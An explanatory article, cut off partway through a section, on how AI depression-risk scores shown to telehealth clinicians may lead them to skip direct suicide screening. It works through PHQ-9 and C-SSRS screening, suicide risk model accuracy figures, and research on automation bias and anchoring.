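# AI depression-risk scores in telehealth and missed suicide screening

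## What the score measures and what suicide screening asks

A depression-risk score is a software estimate of how likely a patient is to have depression, or how severe it is, based on questionnaire answers, health records, speech or written text. Some telehealth services show the score to the clinician before a session. Suicide screening means asking the patient directly about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, usually with a short standard set of questions. Depression and suicidal thoughts often occur together, so a clinician may take a low score as reassurance about both and not ask about suicide.

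In this invented example, a 41-year-old man fills in a telehealth intake form on his phone. He answers eight questions about his mood and energy over the past two weeks, lists his medication and types two lines about sleeping badly since his department got a new manager. The service's software combines these answers with his health record to calculate a depression-risk score. The score is below a threshold, so the dashboard shows a green label reading "low depression risk". His clinician opens the dashboard two minutes before their session. She asks about his sleep and his manager, and he talks readily about both. They agree on a sleep diary and another call in four weeks. Nobody has asked him about suicide, on the form or in the session, so his clinician doesn't know whether he is having suicidal thoughts.

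The software used eight answers, two typed lines and a record to produce a single label. The clinician could not tell from the label which inputs had affected it or how close the score had come to the threshold. She saw it two minutes before the call, so she had read the software's conclusion before she heard from the patient. A service can change the inputs, the output and the time of display independently. For example, it could keep the same score and show it only after the session.

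### Four things that are easily confused

| | What it answers | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Depression-severity score | How severe are this patient's depressive symptoms? | A questionnaire total, or an algorithm that estimates one |
| Suicide risk model | How probable is a suicide attempt or death within a set period, such as 30 or 90 days? | A statistical model, often one that runs on health records |
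| Suicide screening | Does this patient report suicidal thoughts or behaviour? | The patient, in reply to direct questions |
| Suicide risk assessment | How serious is the danger, and what should happen next? | A clinician, in a fuller interview after a positive screen or other cause for concern |

A severity score and a suicide risk model are the easiest pair to confuse, since both can show the clinician the word "low" in a coloured box. The label in the invented session was about depression, but a hurried reader could well have thought it was about suicide, and nothing on the screen would have shown her the mistake. Even a suicide risk model gives only a probability for patients whose data resemble this patient's, without any conversation with him.

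Services sometimes treat a completed suicide screen as if no further assessment were needed. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, a paper on the clinical suicide risk interview, recommends screening at the first clinical encounter and regularly afterwards, but treating the result as a starting point because screening tools predict suicidal behaviour poorly. Some patients are unwilling or unable to disclose suicidal thoughts when asked, and the thoughts themselves come and go. Direct questions can therefore also miss patients at risk, but a patient who is never asked can disclose only by raising the subject himself.

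### The PHQ-9 and question 9

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is a depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Its nine items follow the diagnostic criteria for major depression. Patients report how often they have had each symptom in the past two weeks as not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3), giving a total between 0 and 27. *A Cross-Sectional Study on the Prevalence of Depressive Symptoms*, a survey from Peru, lists the five severity bands: minimal (0 to 4), mild (5 to 9), moderate (10 to 14), moderately severe (15 to 19) and severe (20 to 27).

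Question 9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, and it adds at most 3 points to the total. A patient who has such thoughts nearly every day and answers "not at all" to everything else scores 3, which falls in the minimal band. That combination is presumably rare, but every total from 3 to 24 is compatible with every possible answer to question 9, so a clinician who sees only the total, or a label derived from it, cannot tell how the patient answered it.

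The two are loosely correlated. In *Telehealth-Supported Decision-making Psychiatric Care for Suicidal Ideation*, O'Callaghan, Mahrer and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,581 people who had signed up with the US telehealth company Brightside. At the start, the total of the first eight items correlated with question 9 at 0.38 (where 1 would be a perfect match) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in answers to question 9. These people were seeking treatment and had high average scores, and the link might well be stronger in a more mixed population. The same paper quotes a sensitivity of 88% for the PHQ-9, meaning that it catches 88% of people who have major depressive disorder. That figure doesn't refer to suicide risk, so it is worth checking which condition any accuracy figure for a depression-risk score refers to.

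Question 9 is limited as a screen because it combines passive thoughts of death and thoughts of self-harm in one item and asks only how often they occur. Headway, a company through which more than 85,000 US clinicians deliver care, calls it an imperfect proxy for suicidal ideation because it does not ask directly about planning.

Some services use the PHQ-8, which keeps the first eight questions and drops the ninth. Health systems have adopted it for forms that patients complete at home, because a worrying answer to question 9 needs a prompt clinical response and there may be nobody on duty to give one. That concern is reasonable, but it means that patients are asked directly about suicide only if the clinician asks during the session, as was the case for the man with the new manager.

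### The C-SSRS

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It has a full and a short form, and people use the same abbreviation for both, so a service that reports "doing the C-SSRS" may mean either.

*Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study from Nairobi that used the full scale, describes the scale's four parts. One grades the severity of suicidal thoughts from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, intent with a plan. Another covers the intensity of those thoughts, such as how often they come and how well the person can control them. A third records behaviour, including interrupted attempts and preparations, and the last records the medical seriousness of any actual attempt.

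The short form is a screener. In the primary care version, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, the clinician first asks whether, in the past month, the patient has wished to be dead or to go to sleep and not wake up, and then whether the patient has had actual thoughts of suicide. A "yes" to the second question leads to three more about how specific the thoughts are and whether the patient intends to act on them. After a "no", the clinician goes straight to the last question, about suicidal behaviour over the patient's lifetime and in the past three months, so the screener can be as short as three questions. SAMHSA's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, a page from the US government's mental health agency, says that responders with no formal mental health training can use the questionnaire quickly in the field.

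Each organisation decides how to act on the answers. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, the "yes" and "no" answers inform decisions about referral, counselling or hospital admission, along with other factors such as how recent the thoughts or behaviour were. Some clinics link the two instruments by requiring the clinician to go through the C-SSRS if the patient answers 2 or 3 on question 9, but not if the answer is 1.

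### Where automated scores come from

For the simplest automated score, the software adds up the patient's questionnaire answers and the dashboard shows the total or the band it falls in. More complex versions combine the answers with medical history or earlier treatment.

Other scores are calculated from existing health records, without new information from the patient. One is the Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL), developed by Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC). According to VUMC (2025), VSAIL analyses routine information from electronic health records to calculate a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. A low VSAIL result therefore means something different from a low PHQ-9 total, even if both appear in the same green box.

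Speech and text are a newer source of these estimates. *SimClinician* (2025) presents a simulation testbed for studying how clinicians work with them. It grades depression from 0 to 4 and post-traumatic stress disorder from 0 to 2, and the signals include the sound of the voice, word choice, gaze direction and emotional expression. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care providers, mentions a model trained on patients' online portal messages that predicts suicide-related events over 30 days.

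The guide also makes the best argument for such tools. Questionnaires and interviews assess a patient at the moment of clinical contact and depend on what the patient chooses to report, whereas records and messages may hold signs of distress from the weeks between appointments. The guide still presents the automated models as an adjunct and validated tools such as the C-SSRS as foundational.

### What two telehealth services gather before or around the session

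Brightside is the better documented of the two, mostly by its own staff. The company employs six of the seven people who wrote the 2022 study and all four who wrote *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024).

New Brightside patients complete a digital intake that includes the PHQ-9, an anxiety questionnaire, and questions about medical history and previous suicide attempts. *A Comparative Evaluation of Measurement-Based Psychiatric Care* also lists sleep patterns, family history and earlier medication. An open question invites patients to describe what they are feeling in their own words. A proprietary algorithm then sorts patients into clinical subtypes by their cluster of symptoms and gives the provider treatment recommendations at the start of care. Later, the platform alerts providers when a patient improves, fails to improve,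 gets worse or reports suicidal thoughts.

Lee and colleagues explain that every patient receives the PHQ-9 at intake, including question 9 on suicidal thoughts, and is asked to repeat it every two weeks. Any answer above 0 on question 9 prompts a further question about whether the patient has made specific plans. Repeating the questionnaire matters because, of 120 patients in their sample who first reported a plan later in treatment, 34 had answered "not at all" to question 9 at intake.

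Mimi Winsberg, the company's chief medical officer and a co-author of both studies, said in an interview, Healthcare Innovation's *Brightside Health CMO* (2024), that the provider typically reviews the patient's typed answer along with the structured data. Brightside also offers AI summaries of the chart, which a provider might read before or during the conversation. Separately, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4's ability to predict suicidal crises from the typed answer, using past, de-identified intake texts. They wrote that this use of GPT-4 needed more work before even a pilot in a clinical setting.

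The algorithm that O'Callaghan and colleagues describe recommends treatment and does not grade risk, so the invented session does not depict Brightside. The company's publications do document the general arrangement, in which the patient answers questions alone, software processes the answers, and the clinician sees the result before or while seeing the patient.

Concert Health provides behavioural care, mostly remotely, to patients of primary care practices in 17 US states. *Suicide risk remission in collaborative care* (Hardy, Little and Green, 2025) describes its suicide care pathway; Little works for the company. A patient enters the pathway through question 9, the C-SSRS, another screening tool called the ASQ, or a clinician's own judgment. To move from the "at risk" tier to "risk remission", the patient must answer "no" to question 9 and to the first three C-SSRS questions and go 30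 days without a major disruption such as a hospital stay or a change of medication. The care manager and the psychiatric consultant must also agree to the move. A clinician who sees that a patient has reached remission therefore knows that the patient has answered direct questions about suicide, which a low depression-risk score may not show.

### Automation bias and the displacement of screening

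Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount or not look for other information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automated system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person acts on automated advice that is wrong. The distinction is useful here, although the paper is a commentary that borrows much of its evidence from general medicine.

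If the man in the invented session has suicidal thoughts but only mild symptoms of depression, the green label is correct, and a clinician who relies on it and doesn't ask about suicide makes an omission error. If he is severely depressed, the label is wrong, and the clinician also makes a commission error by sending him off with a sleep diary for four weeks. A service that audits only the accuracy of its scores would find the wrong label but not the unasked question.

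Displacement of screening means that the score, or the workflow built around it, reduces the share of patients whom clinicians ask directly about suicide. If clinicians asked half their patients before the service introduced a score and still ask half of them now, the service is screening too few patients, but the score did not cause the problem.

The idea that a low depression score leads clinicians to skip suicide screening is still a hypothesis, though a supported one. Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the open web up to October 2026 found no study that measured this effect directly. Such a study would compare how often clinicians ask about suicide after seeing a low score with how often they ask similar patients without seeing a score.

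The supporting evidence is indirect. Experiments in other settings show that people rely on automated advice, and *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* names this as a central concern for therapists' tools, especially those that display numerical confidence scores. *Suicide risk assessment*, a paper on the unpredictability of suicidal behaviour, claims that little is typically done to prevent suicide once a patient is classified as low risk. If that is right, a reassuring label changes what clinicians do. But the paper is about classifications of suicide risk, not depression scores, and it argues the point without counting how many patients were asked about suicide.

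Introducing a score could also lead a service to ask more patients about suicide plans than before, if it adds a form like Brightside's at the same time. That form shows the question about plans to every patient who gives a non-zero answer to question 9, whether or not the clinician thinks to ask it.

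## What a low score leaves undetected

A clinician who sees a low score needs to know how many patients with such a score go on to attempt suicide. Researchers have worked this out for suicide risk models, which they build from records of attempts and deaths. If models built to predict suicide attempts still give low scores to many patients who later make one, depression-risk scores are unlikely to do better.

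### A worked example

In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Simon, Johnson and colleagues used the records of almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven US health systems. The patients had seen a mental health specialist, or a primary care clinician who recorded a mental health diagnosis. The team started with 313 possible predictors, including diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and PHQ-9 answers, and statistically screened out the weak ones. They built their risk models on 65% of the visits and tested them on the rest. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43.7% of the suicide attempts within the following 90 days, so the other 56.3% followed visits with lower scores.

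Suppose a suicide attempt follows 100 of a service's 10,000 visits within 90 days. This 1% rate is a round number, somewhat above the 0.62% in the specialist visits that Simon and colleagues studied. The service flags the 500 visits with the highest risk scores (the top 5%). If the model works as well as it did in the study, about 44 of the 100 attempts follow flagged visits and 56 follow unflagged ones.

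| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 456 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 9,444 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The four usual accuracy measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of attempts that the model flagged: 44 out of 100, or 44%.
- Specificity is the share of visits without a later attempt that the model left unflagged: 9,444 out of 9,900, or 95.4%.
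- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged visits that an attempt followed: 44 out of 500, or 8.8%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged visits that no attempt followed: 9,444 out of 9,500, or 99.4%.

The 56 attempts in the unflagged group are the false negatives. They amount to 0.59% of the 9,500 unflagged visits, or about 1 in 170. The risk before scoring was 1 in 100, so a low score reduces the estimated risk by about 40%. This makes a low score much less informative than a flag, which raises the estimate almost ninefold.

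### Why the negative predictive value is so high

The table that gives the model's negative predictive value as 99.4% also shows that the model missed more than half the suicide attempts. The negative predictive value is high because attempts are rare, and most patients would not have made one whatever their score. A service that labeled all 10,000 visits "low risk" without using a model would be right 99% of the time and miss every attempt. The model's negative predictive value is 0.4 percentage points higher than that.

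Negative predictive value looks better when the outcome is rare, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's figure without the base rate. A suicide attempt followed only 0.26% of the primary care visits that Simon and colleagues studied. When the model flagged the top 5% of those visits, its negative predictive value was 99.9%, but it still missed 52% of the attempts.

The threshold matters too. The results tables in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* give the sensitivity for specialist visits at five thresholds. Applied to the same 10,000 visits and 100 attempts, they produce these numbers:

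| Share of visits flagged | Attempts after flagged visits | Attempts after unflagged visits | Rate in the unflagged group | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 83 | 0.84% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 44 | 56 | 0.59% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 58 | 42 | 0.47% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 79 | 21 | 0.28% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 92 | 8 | 0.16% | 99.8% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of missed attempts falls from 83 to 8, while the negative predictive value barely changes. The meaning of "low" therefore depends on the cutoff. A patient in the bottom half of scores is at much lower risk than average, but a patient known only to be outside the top 5% may be at only slightly lower risk. Anyone approving a score should find out what the cutoff is. A service that wants to miss as few attempts as in the last row has to flag half its visits.

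These numbers hold only if the model works as well in a new service, which it may not. *Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt* (2024) covers 1.6 million scheduled mental health intake appointments at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which resemble a first telehealth session more closely than most of the visits in the 2018 study. It tested a model that others had developed for outpatient visits in general. At a specificity of 95%, the model's sensitivity was 37.2%, which in the worked example would mean about 63 missed attempts instead of 56. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, also found that performance at Vanderbilt differed between clinical settings, and they concluded that a model needs recalibrating before it is used in a new setting. That would apply to a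 telehealth company that buys a model developed on hospital records.

### What the AUC does and doesn't tell a buyer

Papers and sales material often lead with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who later attempted suicide a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Simon and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.851 for suicide attempts after specialist visits.

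The AUC summarises how well a model ranks cases across every possible threshold, so it can't show how many attempts the model misses at the one threshold a service uses. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the models for specialist visits had AUCs of about 0.86, yet the top 1% of scores accounted for only 18% to 23% of the attempts in the next 30 days. Miché, Strippoli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model*, write that ranking well in this sense has very little relevance to clinical usefulness.

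One recommended measure is net benefit, which counts the patients the model correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by the harm or cost it causes. The clinic has to set that weight beforehand, for example by deciding that it would accept 99 unnecessary interventions for every necessary one.

The same reasoning applies to the 9,500 unflagged visits. Asking those patients about suicide would mean about 169 conversations with people who won't make an attempt in the next 90 days for each conversation with someone who will. That ratio would be far too high for a hospital admission, but it may be quite acceptable for a screener that can be as short as three questions. A threshold that suits rationing an expensive intervention can therefore be much too high for deciding whom to ask. The calculation assumes that patients at risk will disclose it when asked, and many don't.

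### Reading a depression score as a suicide score

The figures so far come from models that predict suicide attempts. A depression-risk score's sensitivity for depression cannot be used to fill in the four cells of the worked example, because the columns count suicide attempts. *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?* likewise notes that clinicians use depression questionnaires to detect suicide risk, although they were not designed to evaluate it.

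A depression score can be correct and still be low for a patient with suicidal thoughts, so a more accurate score would not fix this problem, which is separate from the false negatives of a suicide risk model. A depression diagnosis in the past five years came first in Simon and colleagues' published lists of predictors of suicide attempts, for both specialist and primary care visits. But the lists also include drug and alcohol problems, earlier suicide attempts, eating disorders, emergency mental health visits and recent benzodiazepine prescriptions. A patient can have several of these and still report only mild symptoms over the past two weeks. Even the full record rarely shows a job loss, a bereavement or the end of a relationship, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data on such events would improve prediction.

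NeuroFlow makes software that scans patients' journal entries for language associated with suicidal thoughts. Healio's *Natural language processing could detect suicide risk missed by typical screenings* (2024) describes a study of 425 patients whom the software had flagged, 344 of whom had completed a PHQ-9 in the previous 30 days. The 177 who had reported suicidal thoughts on it had an average total of 18.45, which is moderately severe. The 167 who had reported none averaged 8.42, which is mild. A dashboard that showed only severity would have labelled a typical patient in the second group as mildly depressed, even though the software had just flagged the patient's writing as a possible sign of suicidal thinking.

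NeuroFlow's chief medical officer, one of the study's principal investigators, told Healio that 58% of the flagged users might otherwise have gone unidentified. That percentage appears to include the 81 people with no recent PHQ-9. Among those who had completed the questionnaire, the figure is 49%. A software flag is weaker evidence than a clinician's interview. The study also included only flagged patients, so it can't show how common suicidal thoughts are among people with mild scores. Counts of later suicide attempts in each PHQ-9 severity band would be much more useful to a service, but they are harder to find.

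### Patients who answer "not at all" to question 9

Simon and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that outpatients who answer "nearly every day" to question 9 are seven times as likely to attempt suicide in the next 90 days as those who answer "not at all". Yet about a third of attempts and deaths occur among patients who answered "not at all". Both findings can be true because so many more people give that answer that even a small risk for each of them adds up to many attempts.

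Some of these patients may have hidden their suicidal thoughts, and others may not have had any until after they completed the form. The counts can't separate the two groups, and neither can Brightside's similar finding about patients who reported a plan only later in treatment. If patients conceal their thoughts on a form, a clinician who has built some trust and asks in person might hear a different answer. If the thoughts develop later, the service has to ask again. In both cases, a clinician can't rely on an earlier "not at all" in the current session.

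Few patients will make up for a missed screening by bringing up suicide themselves. *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?* notes that patients often talk about physical problems and don't mention suicidal thoughts or plans unless asked directly.

### The case for scores

Suicide risk models can still identify higher-risk visits, and in the 2018 study they did so better than question 9 alone. Selecting every mental health visit with any positive answer to question 9 would have found two-thirds of later attempts and deaths, while selecting the top quarter of visits by model score would have found about 80%. The clearest gain was among the highest scores. The top 5% of visits by model score accounted for nearly half of the attempts and deaths, while the 6% of visits with the two most worrying answers to question 9 accounted for a third.

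After specialist visits with scores in the top 0.5%, 12.7% of patients attempted suicide within 90 days, compared with about 0.1% after visits with scores in the bottom half. A clinician who sees a top score therefore has good reason to look more closely. Simon and colleagues concede that their positive predictive value of 5.4% would be too low for a diagnostic test, but note that doctors accept similar values from tools that predict stroke or heart attacks, often over many years instead of 90 days.

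A model can also score patients who haven't answered a depression questionnaire. PHQ-9 answers were available for only about 15% of the visits in the study, and the model still scored the rest. In the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Using Electronic Health Records*, Simon said the tools were accurate enough to help clinicians identify people at high risk and to help health systems contact those who miss appointments.

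Adding patients' own answers to health records can concentrate more of the risk among high scorers. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* used health records and 20 self-report items from emergency department patients. The 28.7% of patients with the highest scores made 64.8% of the suicide attempts in the next month, and the lower-scoring half made only 6.4%. This is probably the best result for a low score in this group of studies, although it depended on asking patients questions. The patients were also at very high risk to begin with. The published figures imply that about 14% of them attempted suicide within the month, and that about 1.7% of the lower-scoring half did, which is still higher than the risk for the average visit in the worked example.

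Every use that Simon and colleagues propose is a response to a high score. They suggest further assessment when the predicted risk is above 5% and a safety plan when it is above 10%. They do not propose that clinicians ask fewer questions when the score is low.

### Direct questions and a model in the same patients

Vanderbilt University Medical Center screened patients with the C-SSRS while its VSAIL model calculated risk in the background, which allowed researchers to compare the two methods. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 120,398 encounters with 83,394 adults between June 2019 and September 2020. Nurses usually asked the screening questions, often when patients arrived in the emergency department. Vanderbilt sorted the answers into four colour-coded categories, from green for no reported suicidal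 thoughts or behaviour to red for suicidal intent or recent suicidal behaviour. A suicide attempt followed within 30 days of 205 encounters.

| What the hospital could have flagged | Share of 30-day attempts found | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of VSAIL scores | 17.1% | 99.9% |
| Red on the C-SSRS | 53.7% | 99.9% |
| Yellow, orange or red on the C-SSRS | 69.3% | 99.9% |
| Top 5% of scores from combined models | 70.2% to 75.6% | 99.9% to 100% |

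The top 5% of VSAIL scores included about 35 of the 205 attempts, so about 170 followed encounters below that threshold. The red category included about 110 attempts, although it covered only around 2.4% of encounters. The negative predictive value was practically the same in every row, so a buyer who compared only that column would have seen no difference between them.

The C-SSRS questions also missed attempts. About 31% of the attempts, or 63 of them, followed encounters in which the patient had reported nothing and was in the green category. Wilimitis and colleagues suggest that the C-SSRS may have performed less well because patients at high risk commonly deny suicidal thoughts. Most patients had given the same set of "no" answers, so the answers could not be used to rank them, but VSAIL could separate them using their medical histories. When the researchers flagged the top tenth of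 combined scores, they found 78% to 80% of attempts at a specificity of 90%. A statistical model using only the C-SSRS answers found 77%, but at a specificity of 76%, so it would have flagged more than twice as many patients.

The C-SSRS was most accurate at predicting attempts in the next few days and became less accurate over longer periods, while VSAIL's accuracy improved slightly. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, 73 were in the top tenth of VSAIL scores but not of C-SSRS scores. Patients in that group were mostly men, and a quarter had no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or attempts. A high VSAIL score could prompt a clinician to ask these patients again after a first "no".

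The study has limits that matter for telehealth. It took place in one medical centre, mainly in emergency departments, hospital wards and day surgery, and it counted only the attempts that Vanderbilt recorded. Patients who screened positive may have received help that prevented an attempt, which would make the C-SSRS look less accurate than it was. By one measure of accuracy, VSAIL performed considerably better for White patients than for others, so a low score may deserve less confidence in some groups. Clinicians did not see the VSAIL scores during the study, so it can't show how a score affects the questions they ask. Vanderbilt later tested that in a randomised trial.

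### Clinicians' judgment with and without a model

Clinicians also misjudge risk. *Doctors, suicide and mental illness* describes a treatment service for doctors in which 21 patients died by suicide, 16 of whom the service had rated as low risk. The ratings may still have been reasonably good, because if the service rated nearly all its patients low, most deaths would fall in that group anyway. The same base-rate problem complicates the interpretation of automated scores.

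Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital made a much larger comparison, which Nonacs (2025) summarises in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*. It covered 89,957 patients whom 2,577 clinicians assessed at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The clinicians conducted a structured interview, which included questions about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, and then rated the risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared how well these ratings and models using 87 items from the same assessments predicted a suicide attempt within 90 days.

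| Setting | AUC of the clinician's overall rating | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Inpatient | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Outpatient | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The models clearly outperformed the clinicians' ratings, especially in the emergency department, where the ratings were only slightly better than chance. But the models depended on what clinicians had written down after asking about suicide, which they combined more consistently than the clinicians did in a single rating. If clinicians stopped asking, the models would lose some of their most important inputs. The researchers therefore suggest showing the estimate immediately after the assessment. The results don't support replacing the questions with a score shown beforehand.

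Brightside's comparison, by Lee and colleagues, is closer to telehealth. Three senior psychiatrists, three senior psychologists and GPT-4 read what patients had typed at intake about how they were feeling, then predicted whether each patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. The sample contained 140 patients who reported a plan at intake, 120 who did so later, and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts.

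| Task and information | Clinicians' average sensitivity | GPT-4 sensitivity | Clinicians' average precision | GPT-4 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at intake, typed text only | 53% | 62% | 70% | 60% |
| Plan at intake, text and attempt history | 59% | 59% | 77% | 54% |
| Later plan, typed text only | 40% | 46% | 59% | 48% |
| Later plan, text and attempt history | 46% | 74% | 69% | 48% |

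Working only from what patients had typed on Brightside's intake form, experienced clinicians missed almost half of those who had reported a suicide plan elsewhere on the form, and GPT-4 missed 38%. Brightside had asked patients about suicide plans, but a dashboard that summarised only the typed text would have left out their answers.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 had its highest sensitivity, 74%, when it predicted later suicide plans and had information about past attempts. But the published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged nearly half of the patients who never reported suicidal thoughts. More than a third of the patients in that comparison later reported a plan, a far higher proportion than a service would normally see. If only 1 in 100 did, and GPT-4 performed the same, about 1.5% of the patients it flagged would later report a plan.

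The study's outcome was patients' own reports of suicidal thoughts and plans, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 or the clinicians predicted attempts. The six clinicians and the researchers all worked for Brightside. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better, but it would still have to infer from a few typed lines what a direct question can establish, at least when the patient is willing to answer.

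### What a meta-analysis adds

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering about 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and study design, pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 6% to 17%. They judged most of the studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias. They also warned that positive predictive value is inflated in studies that compare patients who attempted suicide with a similar number who didn't, because the rate of attempts in these samples is artificially high.

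Spittal and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion than Simon and colleagues. They consider the models no better than older risk scales, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital after self-harm receive an assessment of needs, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and effective aftercare. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, which seems more encouraging but doesn't contradict Spittal and colleagues. A model with that AUC can still miss half the attempts at the threshold a clinic chooses.

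Researchers draw different conclusions from much the same accuracy. Simon and colleagues think the scores can direct extra help to a small group in which attempts are many times more common than average. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide were classified as low risk, and may miss out on care as a result. This objection is strongest when a service gives less care to patients with low scores, and much weaker when it uses the scores only to add care for patients with high ones.

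Spittal and colleagues also report the negative likelihood ratio, the number by which a low score multiplies the odds of the outcome. A service can apply this ratio to its own patients. Their pooled estimates run from 0.2 to 0.6. In the worked example the ratio is 0.59, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.59%. If 2% of a service's patients would otherwise attempt suicide within the period the model covers, a low score would leave a risk of between about 0.4% and 1.2%. At the upper end, a patient with a low score would be at greater risk than the average patient in the worked example.

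## How a score seen first changes what the clinician asks

A low score justifies a modest drop in a clinician's estimate of a patient's risk, but not skipping the question about suicide. In the invented session, the green label could have led the clinician to skip it in at least six ways. Several may operate at once, but they need different remedies. For example, rewording the label will do little if clinicians skip the question because they are running late.

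### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Suppose the clinician would have rated the man's depression at 16 on the PHQ-9 scale without seeing a score, but the dashboard shows 6. If she gives the two numbers equal weight, she arrives at 11. That lowers her rating from moderately severe to moderate, and she may now see less reason to ask about suicide.

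Researchers measure this effect as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a 1 means they adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing an AI system's estimates. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55.

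The researchers also found that wrong advice from the AI overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. The experts were judging whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed an error. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be the ordinary difference between two readings of the same image. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

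Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice about 50% of the weight would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. A depression-risk score is often not independent of the clinician's estimate. If the software calculates the score from the intake form and the clinician reads the same form, she counts the patient's answers twice.

If anchoring explains why clinicians don't ask about suicide, their own ratings of depression should move towards the score. A score shown before the conversation should also affect them more than the same score shown afterwards. Researchers can test this by having some clinicians judge the patient before they see the score. If clinicians stopped asking about suicide but their ratings didn't move, that would be evidence against anchoring.

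### Taking "low depression" to mean "low suicide risk"

A clinician can make this mistake without anchoring, and even when the score is right about the patient's depression. A more accurate score might make the mistake more common by giving her more reason to trust the green label.

If clinicians skip the suicide question because they misread the label, they should ask it much more often when the label reads "mild depressive symptoms; does not measure suicide risk" than when it reads "low risk". If they skip the question equally often with both labels, or skip it even though they can correctly explain what the score covers, misreading is not the cause. None of the experiments in this section tested this, so the explanation is still a conjecture. A service can easily check whether its own clinicians misread the label by showing them a sample dashboard and asking what the green box covers.

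### Believing that screening has already been done

The man's clinician could easily have assumed that his intake form asked about suicide. Brightside's form does, in question 9, but his left that question out.

A clinician who mistakenly believes the form asked about suicide has the same reason to skip the question after a high score as after a low one, although a high score may prompt her to ask anyway. If clinicians ask less often only when scores are low, this belief can't be the whole explanation. Another test is to show the patient's answer to question 9 next to the score, or "not asked" if the form left it out. Clinicians who see "not asked" and still don't ask have some other reason.

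### A narrower search for information

Automation bias includes failing to look for other information. A clinician who expects mild depression may ask about sleep and work, hear plausible answers and feel that she understands the problem. If this is why she doesn't ask about suicide, she will probably skip other questions too, such as those about hopelessness, alcohol and earlier attempts. If she asks about all of those and leaves out only suicide, she has probably misread the label or made a wrong assumption about the form.

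Most experiments on automation bias can't detect whether clinicians ask a narrower range of questions, because participants receive a written case or an image that already contains the relevant facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) let doctors choose their own questions. Thirteen family physicians in Spain, working from home, held 260 voice consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In a randomly chosen subset, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider.

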